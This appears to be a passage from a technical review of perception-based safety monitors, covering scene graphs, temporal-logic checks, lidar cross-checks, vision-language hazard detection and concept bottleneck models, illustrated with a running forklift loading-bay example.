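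The worked examples are two manoeuvres from an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios. Three drawings describe leaving a parallel parking bay. The car stands in the bay, turns into the lane with at least 15 m to the next vehicle behind, and drives on. Passing an obstacle using the oncoming lane has five phases. While changing lanes, for example, the car must stay at least 5 m from the obstacle and at least 30 m from the oncoming vehicle. Each comparison covers a single frame, so a monitor would still need something like temporal logic to check that the phases occur in order.

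Finding the matching part of the graph, a problem called subgraph isomorphism, can be slow. It is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If a drawing has 6 objects and a frame has 30, there are $30 \times 29 \times 28 \times 27 \times 26 \times 25$, or about 428 million, ways to pair them. The names rule out most of these, since a lane can't match a vehicle, and small drawings may be quick to match in practice. But Saxena and colleagues concede that the computation time limits the method's use on a running system and that they still need a suitable alternative.

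The algorithm also assumes that at most one part of the scene matches the drawing, which would often be false at a loading bay. If one worker is beside a parked forklift and another is beside a moving one, both pairs match "worker near forklift". An algorithm that checked only the pair with the parked forklift would miss the danger from the moving one.

### When a proof about the graph is a proof about the bay

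All of these methods prove something about a sequence of graphs. The proof holds for the real bay only if the graphs are right, though they don't have to be right about everything. Let $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{q}$ be the monitor's values and let $p$ and $q$ be the truth. Suppose that in every frame

$$p \Rightarrow \hat{p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{q} \Rightarrow q$$

Any trace that passes the check also obeys the rule in reality if the labels never miss a worker beside the forklift and never describe a moving forklift as stationary. The labels may still invent a worker or describe a stationary forklift as moving. The missed worker in frame 2 breaks the first condition. Engineers can make such errors rarer by triggering the rule at three metres instead of two, or by treating every doubtful shape as a worker, but either change will cause more false alarms.

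In the 2024 driving experiments, the team avoided the problem by taking the graphs from the simulator's record of where everything was. Toledo later tried real camera images. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, labelled each vehicle, person and bicycle with a direction and a distance range. Three rules required a fast-moving car to brake when something was within a certain range. On 199 recordings from Waymo's cars, the monitors detected 27 of 34 violations. In one of the seven misses, the model placed a car that was almost 40 m away in the "40 to 60 m" range.

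The monitors also raised four false alarms. Toledo reports a false-alarm rate of 1% or less for each rule, but in most recordings the car never went fast enough for the rule to apply. Among the cases where the car was fast enough and obeyed the rule, the rate is about 15%. Toledo also gave the model correct boxes around the objects, so the test largely excluded the kind of error that hid the worker in frame 2. Even with the boxes, the model needed more than five seconds per image.

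Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, ran temporal formulas offline over graphs from 850 real driving recordings to find events such as another vehicle cutting in from the right. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of events found, and where 1 is perfect. Graphs from the camera alone scored only 0.33 on cut-ins. Adding the dataset's own records of position and speed raised the score to 0.81, and adding detailed maps raised it to 0.86. The researchers conclude that camera-only graphs are currently too noisy to be reliable.

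Many of the remaining errors involved object identity. Ramdhan and colleagues used SceneFlow, a later tool from Woodlief's group, whose formulas can refer to the same object across frames. But if the tracking software gives a car a new number halfway through a manoeuvre, the formula treats it as two cars, neither of which completes the manoeuvre. The researchers could still trace each error to either the graph or the formula.

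### Checking the object list against another sensor

One way to catch wrong graphs is to test them against evidence that doesn't come from the same network. Hallyburton and Pajic compared graphs from two sensors. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) use a simpler test that works without naming the object. If the lidar shows something standing on the road, the object list should contain something there.

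One monitor arranges the lidar's measurements as an image and works upwards from the bottom row, where the road begins. It treats neighbouring points as road while the slope between them stays below about five degrees, and a steeper rise as a possible obstacle. It always keeps points that are clearly above the road and below the height a car can pass under. For doubtful points, it also uses two neural networks, which can add points to the clear cases but can't remove any, so a network's mistake can't erase an obvious obstacle. The monitor then turns the points it has kept into a map of occupied space and compares it with the object list.

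Buerkle and colleagues tested it with PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on about 3,000 objects near the car. PointPillars reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. In one scene, changing this threshold by 0.1 made it miss a truck directly ahead.

| Confidence threshold | Missed by PointPillars | False alarms from PointPillars | Missed with the monitor | False alarms with the monitor |
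|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

The combined system missed four objects, all largely hidden behind nearer cars that it did detect. The extra false alarms came from things like low branches, roadside plants and spray from a wet road.

At the loading bay, a lidar could detect the missed worker in frame 2 as a solid object that was not on the object list. If the site treated every unlisted object as a worker, the deadline would start in frame 2 and the monitor would report the violation in frame 5. The same rule would start a deadline for an unlisted pallet.

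This check depends on the lidar getting reflections from every relevant object in view. Buerkle and colleagues found more than two measurement points on over 99.8% of the relevant objects in their dataset. The few with none were completely hidden, and the researchers leave hidden objects to other methods. PointPillars and the monitor used the same lidar, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The researchers recommend adding other kinds of sensor in a finished car.

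The check also covers only part of what the loading-bay rule needs. It counts any overlap between the map and an object as a detection, so it can confirm that something is there, but not that it is a worker or that a forklift is moving. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design that also checks whether each object's recorded motion is plausible. That might expose a forklift that is labelled as parked while its position keeps changing.

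### What can be checked on an end-to-end system

An end-to-end driving system may have no object list, but it does produce a path or a command. Software can check some rules on that output alone, for example that a forklift's planned speed never exceeds 2 m/s. With a lidar map of occupied space, it can also check that the path doesn't run into anything, without knowing what the objects are. A rule that lets the forklift pass close to a pallet but not close to a worker requires object labels, which have to come from a source other than the output.

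REDriver, an influential system by Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), checks the paths planned by Baidu's driving system, Apollo, against Chinese traffic laws. It expresses the laws as formulas with time limits in seconds. One requires a car close to the stop line at a red light to slow below 0.5 m/s within three seconds, unless it is turning right. REDriver calculates how close the planned path comes to breaking a law and adjusts the path if the margin is too small. At one simulated junction, Apollo obeyed the traffic-light law in 40 of 100 runs by itself and in as many as 99 with REDriver. The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average. But Apollo is modular, and REDriver relies on its predictions about vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Sun and colleagues also assume that the sensor data are accurate.

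Toledo's dissertation extends this kind of correction to black-box driving systems. A program called M4PC builds its own scene graph and works out which rules apply at that moment. Each rule limits the commands the car may carry out. For example, a red light might require negative acceleration. If the driving system's command falls outside the limits, M4PC substitutes the nearest permitted one. It handles only rules about a single moment, because the right correction for a rule about a sequence depends on what has already happened.

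The corrected command always satisfies the rules that M4PC applies, but M4PC chooses those rules from its graph. Toledo ran it once with perfect graphs from the simulator and once with graphs that a neural network helped to build from camera images. Comparing the two gives a direct measure of what errors in the graph cost. The numbers are average infractions per drive:

| System and infraction | No correction | Perfect graphs | Camera-based graphs |
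|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, stop signs | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TCP, collisions with vehicles | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| InterFuser, red lights | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The camera-based graphs worked almost as well as the perfect ones for stop signs, but nearly all of the benefit disappeared for red lights. TCP's collisions rose with the camera-based graphs, which Toledo attributes to giving M4PC only stop-sign rules for TCP. That can't be the whole explanation, because collisions fell when M4PC used the same rules with perfect graphs, although the numbers are small enough for chance to play a part.

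M4PC does have one advantage: because its graph comes from a separate network, it may still include a pedestrian whom the driving system overlooks.

The score monitor's only output is a number, but a site could still write a temporal rule about it:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{score} > 0.8 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 3}\, q)$$

If a wheel sensor on the forklift supplied $q$, software could check this rule exactly. Passing this check would prove that the forklift stops in time whenever the score is high. Finding out how often the score is high when a worker is near would require testing the score.

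## Does labelled structure find hazards better or worse?

Correct labels help a model find hazards, often by a lot, but labels the model predicts itself help less and sometimes make the result worse. For example, M4PC lost nearly all its benefit at red lights when its graphs came from a camera instead of the simulator. Tests on laboratory scenes, surgical images and simulated kitchens gave similar results. Several of the best results come from systems that keep learned features alongside the labels.

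### Three facts at 95% each

The loading-bay alarm depends on three facts: somebody is on foot in the bay, that person is within 2 m of the forklift, and the forklift is moving. Suppose the network gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all three right is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

The alarm would therefore miss about one dangerous moment in seven. If a rule needed ten such facts, all ten would be correct only 60% of the time.

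The assumption of independence makes little difference here. The network would get everything right 85% of the time if the three errors never happened together and 95% of the time if they always did, so 86% is close to the worst case.

Multiplying the error rates also makes false alarms rare when all three facts are false. The network would have to get all three wrong at once, which would happen about once in 8,000 such moments. But when a worker stands beside a parked forklift, only one fact is false, so a single error can set off the alarm. This would happen in about 4.5% of such moments.

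A danger usually lasts for several frames, so there is more than one chance to detect it. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a danger in three consecutive frames would be only 0.3%. But an alarm that sounds whenever any one of three frames meets the rule would also sound falsely for the worker beside the parked forklift about 13% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames are also rarely independent, since a pillar that hides a worker in one frame probably hides them in the next.

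Joint training can help when the errors are regular, as with the slow forklifts that always get a low "moving" value, because the predictor learns to correct for those errors. It can't help when the encoder gives the same output for a hidden worker as for an empty bay.

None of this shows that the score monitor would find more hazards; only tests can show which monitor does. The score monitor doesn't have to output three separate facts, but its score still depends on evidence of a person, a distance and a movement.

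### Laboratory hazards with and without a graph

The most direct test so far is *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models*, by Trishna Chakraborty and colleagues. Laboratory accidents mostly survive as written reports, and staging a chemical spill for a camera is dangerous, so the researchers generated their pictures:

1. GPT-5 turned written laboratory scenarios into scene graphs. It also recorded which hazards, if any, were actually occurring, and two people reviewed its work.
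2. An image generator drew five pictures from each of 394 graphs.
3. Gemini 3 Pro compared each picture with its graph and kept 1,207 pictures of 362 scenarios. A little over a third were hazardous.

Seven vision-language models then classified each scene as hazardous or not in four settings: the image alone, the image with an instruction to write a scene graph before answering, the image with the original graph, and the original graph alone. The researchers scored the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported hazards that are real) and recall (the share of real hazards that the model detects).

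| Model | Image only | Image, model writes a graph first | Image and original graph | Original graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
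| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Every model did best with the original graph and no picture. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models have enough knowledge of safety but have difficulty extracting objects and relations from pixels.

That is probably right, but a graph would help a real monitor less than it did in the experiment. The pictures came from the graphs, so the original graph could not have missed anything important. It was also short, because GPT-5 included only the objects and relations needed to represent the scenario. A detector in a real laboratory would list every bottle on the bench, and the model would have to work out which one mattered. GPT-5 also took the graph and the hazard record from the same text. The last column is therefore closer to an upper bound on how well labelled monitors would perform than to a forecast.

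When given both the image and the graph, the models were told to rely on the image and use the graph only to confirm what was visible. This may explain why they did worse than with the graph alone. Gemini 3 Pro also helped choose the pictures on which it was then tested. In a sample of 394 pictures that people also checked, it had rejected 125 that they accepted, often because it overlooked fine details. Removing pictures that Gemini finds hard probably raised its image-only score.

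The first two columns of scores are the useful comparison for someone designing a monitor, because neither setting supplies a perfect graph. Writing a graph first raised the scores of the weaker models and barely changed those of the two Gemini models. Llama's apparent gain means little, since 97% of its answers in that setting were in an invalid format and didn't count.

Even the real gains came with more false alarms. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a graph first, its recall rose from 47% to 68%, but its precision fell from 94% to 73%. In this dataset, that means roughly 78 more hazards found and 83 more false alarms per 1,000 images. At a site where only 1% of images showed a hazard, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean about two more hazards found and 130 more false alarms per 1,000 images.

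Scores also depended on whether the graph included "Hazard" attributes, which record an object's inherent properties, such as "flammable" or "breakable". The scores above are for graphs without them. Adding them in the graph-only setting raised the F1 of LLaVA, the weakest model, from 0.54 to 0.72, but lowered Mistral's from 0.92 to 0.81, Llama's from 0.88 to 0.77 and Qwen's from 0.93 to 0.87. Claude and the Gemini models lost at most 0.01.

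Performance fell mostly because of false alarms. Mistral's precision dropped from 88% to 68%, while its recall rose slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues think the attributes lead models to infer hazards that aren't present. A beaker labelled "breakable" may be intact, and a forklift labelled "can crush" may be parked with nobody near it.

### Perception errors in newer models

All seven models date from January 2026 or earlier. Newer models are better, but perception is still a weak point. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell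 to 85.8%.

Much of that fall could come from requiring all four answers to be right. If each were independently right 97% of the time, all four would be right about 89% of the time. Errors can therefore accumulate even without a chain of labels. A camera monitor judges the same bay thousands of times a day, so its consistency matters more than its accuracy on a single try.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, which fits the finding that the Gemini models did not benefit from writing a graph first. If a model has misread the picture, writing more text about it may only repeat the mistake. However, the 73% is a share of the errors on this exam, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor would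 misperceive a scene.

Other recent tests have found perceptual errors that many models share. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed all three attempts at the same 461 of 2,876 visual questions, though this count was made before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the mistakes that models made on 387 visual tasks, with and without an agent program that let them work through many steps. The program reduced misjudgements of size, distance or fit from 137 to 105, but it barely changed how often models took objects that overlap in the image to be lined up in depth (102 times without the program and 101 with it).

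At the loading bay, this error could place a worker beside the forklift when the worker is ten metres behind it. Both monitors could make this error, but only the labelled monitor would display a statement that an operator with a better view could reject.

### Training a model to write the graph first

Instead of only asking for a graph, engineers can train a model to produce one. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with a method called SAGA, short for Scene-graph-Aware Guided Attention. For each training image, the model writes several answers, each with a scene graph followed by a verdict. An answer $o$ earns a reward for having the right format and another for reaching the correct verdict $o_{gt}$:

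$$R(o) = R_{\text{format}}(o) + R_{\text{correct}}(o, o_{gt})$$

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. SAGA also trains the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the words it writes. The researchers had an image generator mark the part of each picture relevant to the hazard. If $M_i$ is 1 for patches inside that part and 0 elsewhere, and $P_i$ is the attention on patch $i$ while the model writes its verdict, the overlap is

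$$D = \frac{2\sum_i M_i P_i}{\sum_i M_i + \sum_i P_i}$$

Training penalises the model when $D$ is low. The researchers used 841 of their generated images for training and 256 for testing, with no scenario in both groups. They also collected 21 real photographs from the web, 13 of them showing a hazard. The table gives F1 scores:

| Model | Test images, before | Test images, graph training without attention | Test images, SAGA | Real photographs, before | Real photographs, SAGA |
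|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

On average, SAGA nearly doubled F1 on the generated images. It at least tripled F1 on the real photographs, but these contained only 13 hazards. Each of the three models found one hazard before training. After training, two models found four each and the third found seven. None raised a false alarm on the eight safe photographs before or after training. The photographs were also easier than a security camera's view, since most showed one isolated violation.

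SAGA also helped on harder pictures. On the 125 that Gemini had rejected but people had accepted, it raised Gemma's F1 from 0.32 to 0.51, though Gemma still missed about two-thirds of the hazards.

These are large improvements for models small enough to run on modest hardware at a site, but the study doesn't show that the graph caused them. The researchers compared SAGA with models that had no training on laboratory hazards, and with a version of SAGA that left out the attention training. They didn't train the same models on the same 841 images to give a verdict without a graph, so some of the improvement could come from training on the task.

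The reward also doesn't depend on whether the graph is correct. A model that wrote a false graph in the right format and then reached the right verdict would earn the full reward. The verdict doesn't have to depend on the graph either, because the model can still use the image while writing the verdict, and the attention training encourages it to. So an operator who read SAGA's graph would have no guarantee that it was accurate or that the verdict was based on it.

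### Training on human-like steps

*Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday scenes, includes the comparison that SAGA lacks. The researchers trained language models to judge safety in steps based on how they believe people do it. A model divides a description of a scene into clauses, decides whether each clause makes the scene safer, less safe or neither, and rates the whole scene on a five-point scale from "no risk" to "extremely high risk". For a man on a skateboard in front of a bus, the bus makes the scene less safe, his helmet makes it safer, and the trees behind him do neither.

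The dataset has 3,105 scenes, spread evenly over the five ratings, with 705 set aside for testing. The language models read written descriptions of the images, so the evaluation tests reasoning about a scene much more than perception of it.

The study trained five models in several ways. *Answer-only* training used just the final rating. *Plain step* training had the model write out every step before the rating. The study's own method trained a separate small set of added weights for each step, then another set to combine them. The study also gave the plain step models human-written clause labels, to measure how well the models did when every earlier step was right.

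| Model | Answer only | Plain steps | Plain steps, with human labels | Researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% | 68.2% | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.6% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Intern 2.5 7B | 72.9% | 73.2% | 77.3% | 74.6% |

Plain step training did worse than answer-only training on three of the five models, though the difference on Gemma was negligible. With human labels, step training beat answer-only training every time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulated error. During training, each step follows correct earlier steps, but in use the model builds on its own steps, including its mistakes.

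However, the multiplication from the loading bay would predict much worse results than the models achieved. They got about 79% to 87% of the clause labels right, judging by the first and last label in each answer, and a typical scene has five or six labels. At 83% accuracy per label, every label in a scene would be right only about 36% of the time, yet the final rating was right in 65% to 73% of scenes. Many labelling mistakes must have been harmless, because the model still has the full description when it gives its rating.

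Experiments with deliberately wrong labels support this explanation. Swapping "safer" and "less safe" throughout the human labels lowered accuracy by only 7 to 12 percentage points. Labelling every clause neutral lowered it much more, to between 20% and 52%. The labels therefore affect the rating, but unlike the labels in a concept bottleneck model, they don't determine it alone.

Some objects also have no single correct label. Jiang and colleagues point out that a fire hydrant makes a scene safer if there is a fire but may also suggest a risk of fire.

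On all five models, the paper's own method beat every alternative tested, including some that added several sets of weights or a separate network to score the answers. It led the next-best method by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, or about 5 to 16 of the 705 test scenes. A lead of five scenes could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to explain a lead on all five models. The method led answer-only training by 1.4 to 6 points.

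This suggests that human-like steps can help if the training deals with the errors they introduce, but it doesn't show that the models reason as people do. The researchers found that information from each clause gathers in its label in the early layers and influences the rating in later ones, which they consider similar to the stages of human judgement. But they had trained the models to write labels before ratings, and they didn't compare the models' internal processing with measurements from people. The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might gain less, as the Gemini models did in the laboratory test.

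### Graphs that keep learned features

Labels can make the information in an image easier for a network to use, though they can't add any. In road-risk research, the toolkit *roadscene2vec* (2021) used handwritten rules, for instance about distance, to define relations between road users, and gave the resulting graph to a network that rated the danger. *RS2G* (2024) replaced the handwritten rules with relations that a network learned, partly because rules written for one set of roads transferred poorly to others. Later projects in surgery and robotics have also kept learned features for each object.

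Murali, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Graph Representations for Critical View of Safety Assessment*, applied the idea to keyhole surgery for removing the gallbladder. Before cutting, the surgeon should achieve a "critical view of safety", which is associated with fewer injuries to the bile duct. It has three criteria:

- exactly two tubes enter the gallbladder;
- the surgeon has cleared a triangular area of fat and connective tissue;
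- the lower part of the gallbladder is separated from the surface behind it, called the cystic plate.

The researchers used 11,090 images from 201 operations. An object detector finds the anatomy and instruments in each image. The graph records each object's position, class probabilities and learned visual features, and a second network uses it to predict whether the image meets each of the three criteria. The researchers scored each system by mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks images that meet a criterion above those that don't, with 100 as a perfect score.

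When the detector had learned from simple boxes drawn around the anatomy, a network that received only the labelled layout scored 48.4, below the 51.7 of an ordinary image classifier that needed no boxes. The graph with learned features scored 60.7, and also training the system to redraw the image from its graph raised this to 63.6. Removing the learned features from that last version lowered the score to 59.7, and removing the classes and positions instead lowered it to 60.8.

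The researchers also trained detectors on exact outlines of the anatomy. The scores for each criterion help explain what labels and features contribute:

| Criterion | Image with labelled outlines added | Learned features only | Graph with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tubes | 65.9 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| Cleared triangle | 52.6 | 54.9 | 60.7 |
| Separated from the cystic plate | 61.8 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

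Explicit labels helped most with the two tubes, which a detector can find and count. The other two criteria depend on how thoroughly the surgeon has cleared the tissue. The detector often failed on those areas, and learned features did better. At the loading bay, labels might likewise work better for "a worker is within 2 m of a forklift" than for "this load looks unstable".

Murali and colleagues also reduced the harm from detection errors by randomly shifting the boxes during training, so the second network learned not to depend on their exact positions. This didn't always work. In one example, the detector missed the cystic plate and the graph system judged the image wrongly, while the network with only learned features got it right.

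Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested graphs on a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The robot had 24 tasks, such as closing a drawer or turning on a tap, so the results concern control more than hazard detection. Each object in the graph has a bounding box and learned features from a cropped image of it. The system scores every object for relevance and discards those with low scores before choosing an action.

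| Robot's input | Success rate | Success rate with unfamiliar objects added |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Graph of all objects | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Graph of selected objects (SIR) | 19.5% | 19.2% |

Graphs with names and boxes but no learned features scored only about 11%. Unlike the image-based robot, SIR also had help from the researchers, who set how many objects it should keep for each task and guided it towards the relevant ones during training. Without that help it scored 18.4%, and adding unfamiliar objects reduced this to 15.5%.

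The graph can reveal when a robot relies on a shortcut, because discarded objects can't pass their features to the action network. When closing a single door, SIR discarded the door and kept almost nothing except the robot's own arm and gripper, yet it still succeeded about 65% of the time. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned a fixed movement that worked because the doors in the dataset were usually in similar places. The whole-image robot might use the same shortcut, but heat maps of its attention covered nearly the entire image, so the researchers couldn't tell from them.

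The graphs in the table came from the simulator's own record of which pixels belonged to which object. When Mattes and colleagues used a trained detector to find the objects instead, the score for a robot using a graph of all objects fell from 15.9% to 12.5%, below that of the whole-image robot. The graph-based robot had been trained only on perfect graphs, without any detector mistakes. The researchers plan to train it on detected graphs, which would show how much of the loss it can recover.

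## What happens when labels are wrong, misleading or missing?

No camera network always supplies correct labels. A label can be false, or it can be true but misleading if its numerical value carries information that its name doesn't describe. A scene can also contain something that the system has no suitable label for, which contributed to a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018. Engineers have remedies for all three failures, but each involves a trade-off.

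### A false label that looks right

Suppose a worker in grey overalls crouches beside the forklift at the loading bay and appears on the operator's screen as a small grey shape. The operator knows from experience that about 30% of such shapes are people. The score monitor displays 0.55 with no explanation, so the operator keeps looking. The labelled monitor mistakes the worker for a pallet and displays "pallet, within 2 m of, forklift 1".

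If the operator believes that the network confuses workers and pallets only 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the shape is a worker after all:

$$P(\text{worker} \mid \text{"pallet"}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 0.02$$

At 2%, it seems reasonable to stop looking. But the 5% is an average that includes many easy cases, such as people standing upright in daylight. If the network labels half of all crouching workers as pallets, the chance is much higher:

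$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.50}{0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 0.18$$

The operator is far too confident because the label fits what is on the screen. An obviously wrong label, such as "aeroplane", would have done less harm, because the operator would have looked again. These figures are invented, but they show how a plausible false label can do more damage than an unexplained number.

People can correct a false label if they notice that it is false. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies skin lesions. In one image, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model switched to the correct diagnosis. The researchers already knew the correct diagnosis, but a doctor who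 didn't might have taken the label as a good reason to believe the wrong one.

### Who makes the corrections

Corrections help most when the person making them is right about the things the network gets wrong. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested this with pictures of two types of fictional robot, distinguished by features such as the shape of their feet. The researchers wrote the rule that determined each robot's type, so they knew every true label.

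An ordinary end-to-end network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model with the right set of concepts managed 84.5% by itself. Its accuracy after at most one correction per robot depended on who made the correction:

| Source of the correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 84.5% |
| Perfect labels | 91.8% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time on every concept | 88.6% |
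| Language model, right about 80% of the time overall | 83.9% |

The expert and the language model were about equally accurate, but the language model's answers made the results slightly worse. Its mistakes were mostly about whether a robot had knees, a concept that the bottleneck model detected no better than chance. An operator who watches the same blurry video as the network may likewise misjudge whether workers are crouching, while a colleague standing in the bay would not.

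Another option is for the system to refer uncertain cases to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on Sudoku boards. Their bottleneck model predicted 27 labels, one for each row, column and block, and then classified the board as valid or invalid. Both this model and an end-to-end network could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. With clear images, the bottleneck model handled about 80% of the boards alone, compared with under 3% for the end-to-end network. With blurry images, the bottleneck model handled 59%, which rose to 71% when a person checked up to three labels on each uncertain board.

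Labels work unusually well for Sudoku because a board is valid exactly when all 27 labels are true. There is also time to resolve doubts about a board, whereas a safety monitor has to respond immediately when a forklift is rolling towards a worker.

### How a true label can mislead

Concept leakage can occur even when every label on the screen is correct. Suppose the encoder at the loading bay gives a moving forklift a "moving" value of 0.62 by day and 0.68 by night, because the forklift's headlights make it easier to detect in the dark. The screen displays "moving" for any value above 0.5, so the operator sees the same correct label day and night.

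The predictor, however, receives the numbers. Suppose that 10% of the daytime training clips of moving forklifts show a dangerous moment, but 60% of the night clips do, because the night shift loads trucks on foot. The model has no label for the time of day. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the error in its danger score, and a steep curve can fit both figures:

$$\text{danger} = \sigma(44 \cdot \text{moving} - 29.5)$$

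This gives $\sigma(-2.22)$, about 0.10, by day and $\sigma(0.42)$, about 0.60, by night. The predictor has learned to distinguish day from night by a difference of 0.06 in a value that is supposed to describe movement. If the designers train the encoder and predictor jointly, the error in the danger score can also push the encoder to widen that difference.

This causes several problems. An operator who wonders why the score rises at dusk will find that none of the displayed labels has changed. If the site installs brighter lamps and the night value drops to 0.62, the danger score drops to 0.10 while people are still loading trucks on foot. If the operator sets the value for a moving forklift to 1 during the day to confirm that one is moving, the danger score jumps from 0.10 to almost exactly 1, even though the label was already right.

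*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy that a model achieves beyond the best possible accuracy with true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_{\text{model}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0)$$

If half the clips are from the day and half from the night, 35% of them are dangerous overall. A predictor whose only input was that the forklift was moving would do best by always outputting "safe", and would be right 65% of the time. The leaky predictor outputs "safe" in the day and "dangerous" at night and is right 75% of the time, so $\Lambda$ is 10 percentage points. Leakage therefore tends to look like an improvement until somebody corrects a label or conditions change.

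### Early demonstrations and attempted cures

Researchers identified the problem soon after Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the early evidence to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that a network could predict a concept accurately while relying at least partly on irrelevant parts of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concepts are continuous values such as probabilities, the predictor can extract information from them about other concepts or the final answer.

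An obvious fix is to round the values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" models, introduced in 2022, whose predictors receive only a yes or no for each concept. At the loading bay, 0.62 and 0.68 would both become 1, so the predictor could no longer tell day from night. Its accuracy on the clips would fall from 75% to 65%, and it would no longer receive information about the encoder's uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues (2022), who worked on hard models, also tried predicting concepts one after another and adding a side channel for information that the concepts lacked.

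Other fixes for leakage assume different causes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal by Sawada and Nakamura, who thought leakage occurred because the bottleneck was too small for everything in an image, and so added extra unnamed concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the information that concepts carry about the image, while preserving their information about the answer. It reports much less leakage and higher accuracy across six kinds of bottleneck model. But such a penalty might not remove the loading bay's leak, because the time of day does help to predict danger.

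### Extracting concepts from a trained model

If leakage comes from a poor choice of concepts, a better list might reduce it. De Santis and colleagues, working at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, take their list from a network that has already learned the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the network's internal numbers as separate features, and the researchers discard those that are almost never active.
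2. For each remaining feature, the language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
4. The researchers train a new layer to predict these labels, and a simple classifier to compute the answer from them.

A name is only a guess about what a feature responds to, so the names were not attached directly to the features, even though doing so would have saved work.

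Accuracy depends on how many concepts the model can use, so the researchers compared methods at the same level of conciseness, where five concepts on average account for at least 95% of the contributions to a class's score:

| Task | Original black box | Best earlier concept method tested | MIT method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
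| Everyday images | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The new method beat the earlier ones on every task but was still less accurate than the black box. In MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis says the number of concepts is limited because "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

The researchers used random words as concepts to test whether the model relied on the concepts' meaning. Random words should be of little help in identifying a bird, so if they work well, the model must be getting its information some other way. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, almost matched the black box with random words, using only one or two per prediction. Its designers had assigned each concept to particular species and marked it as present only in pictures of those species, so a random word assigned only to sparrows would work much like the label "sparrow".

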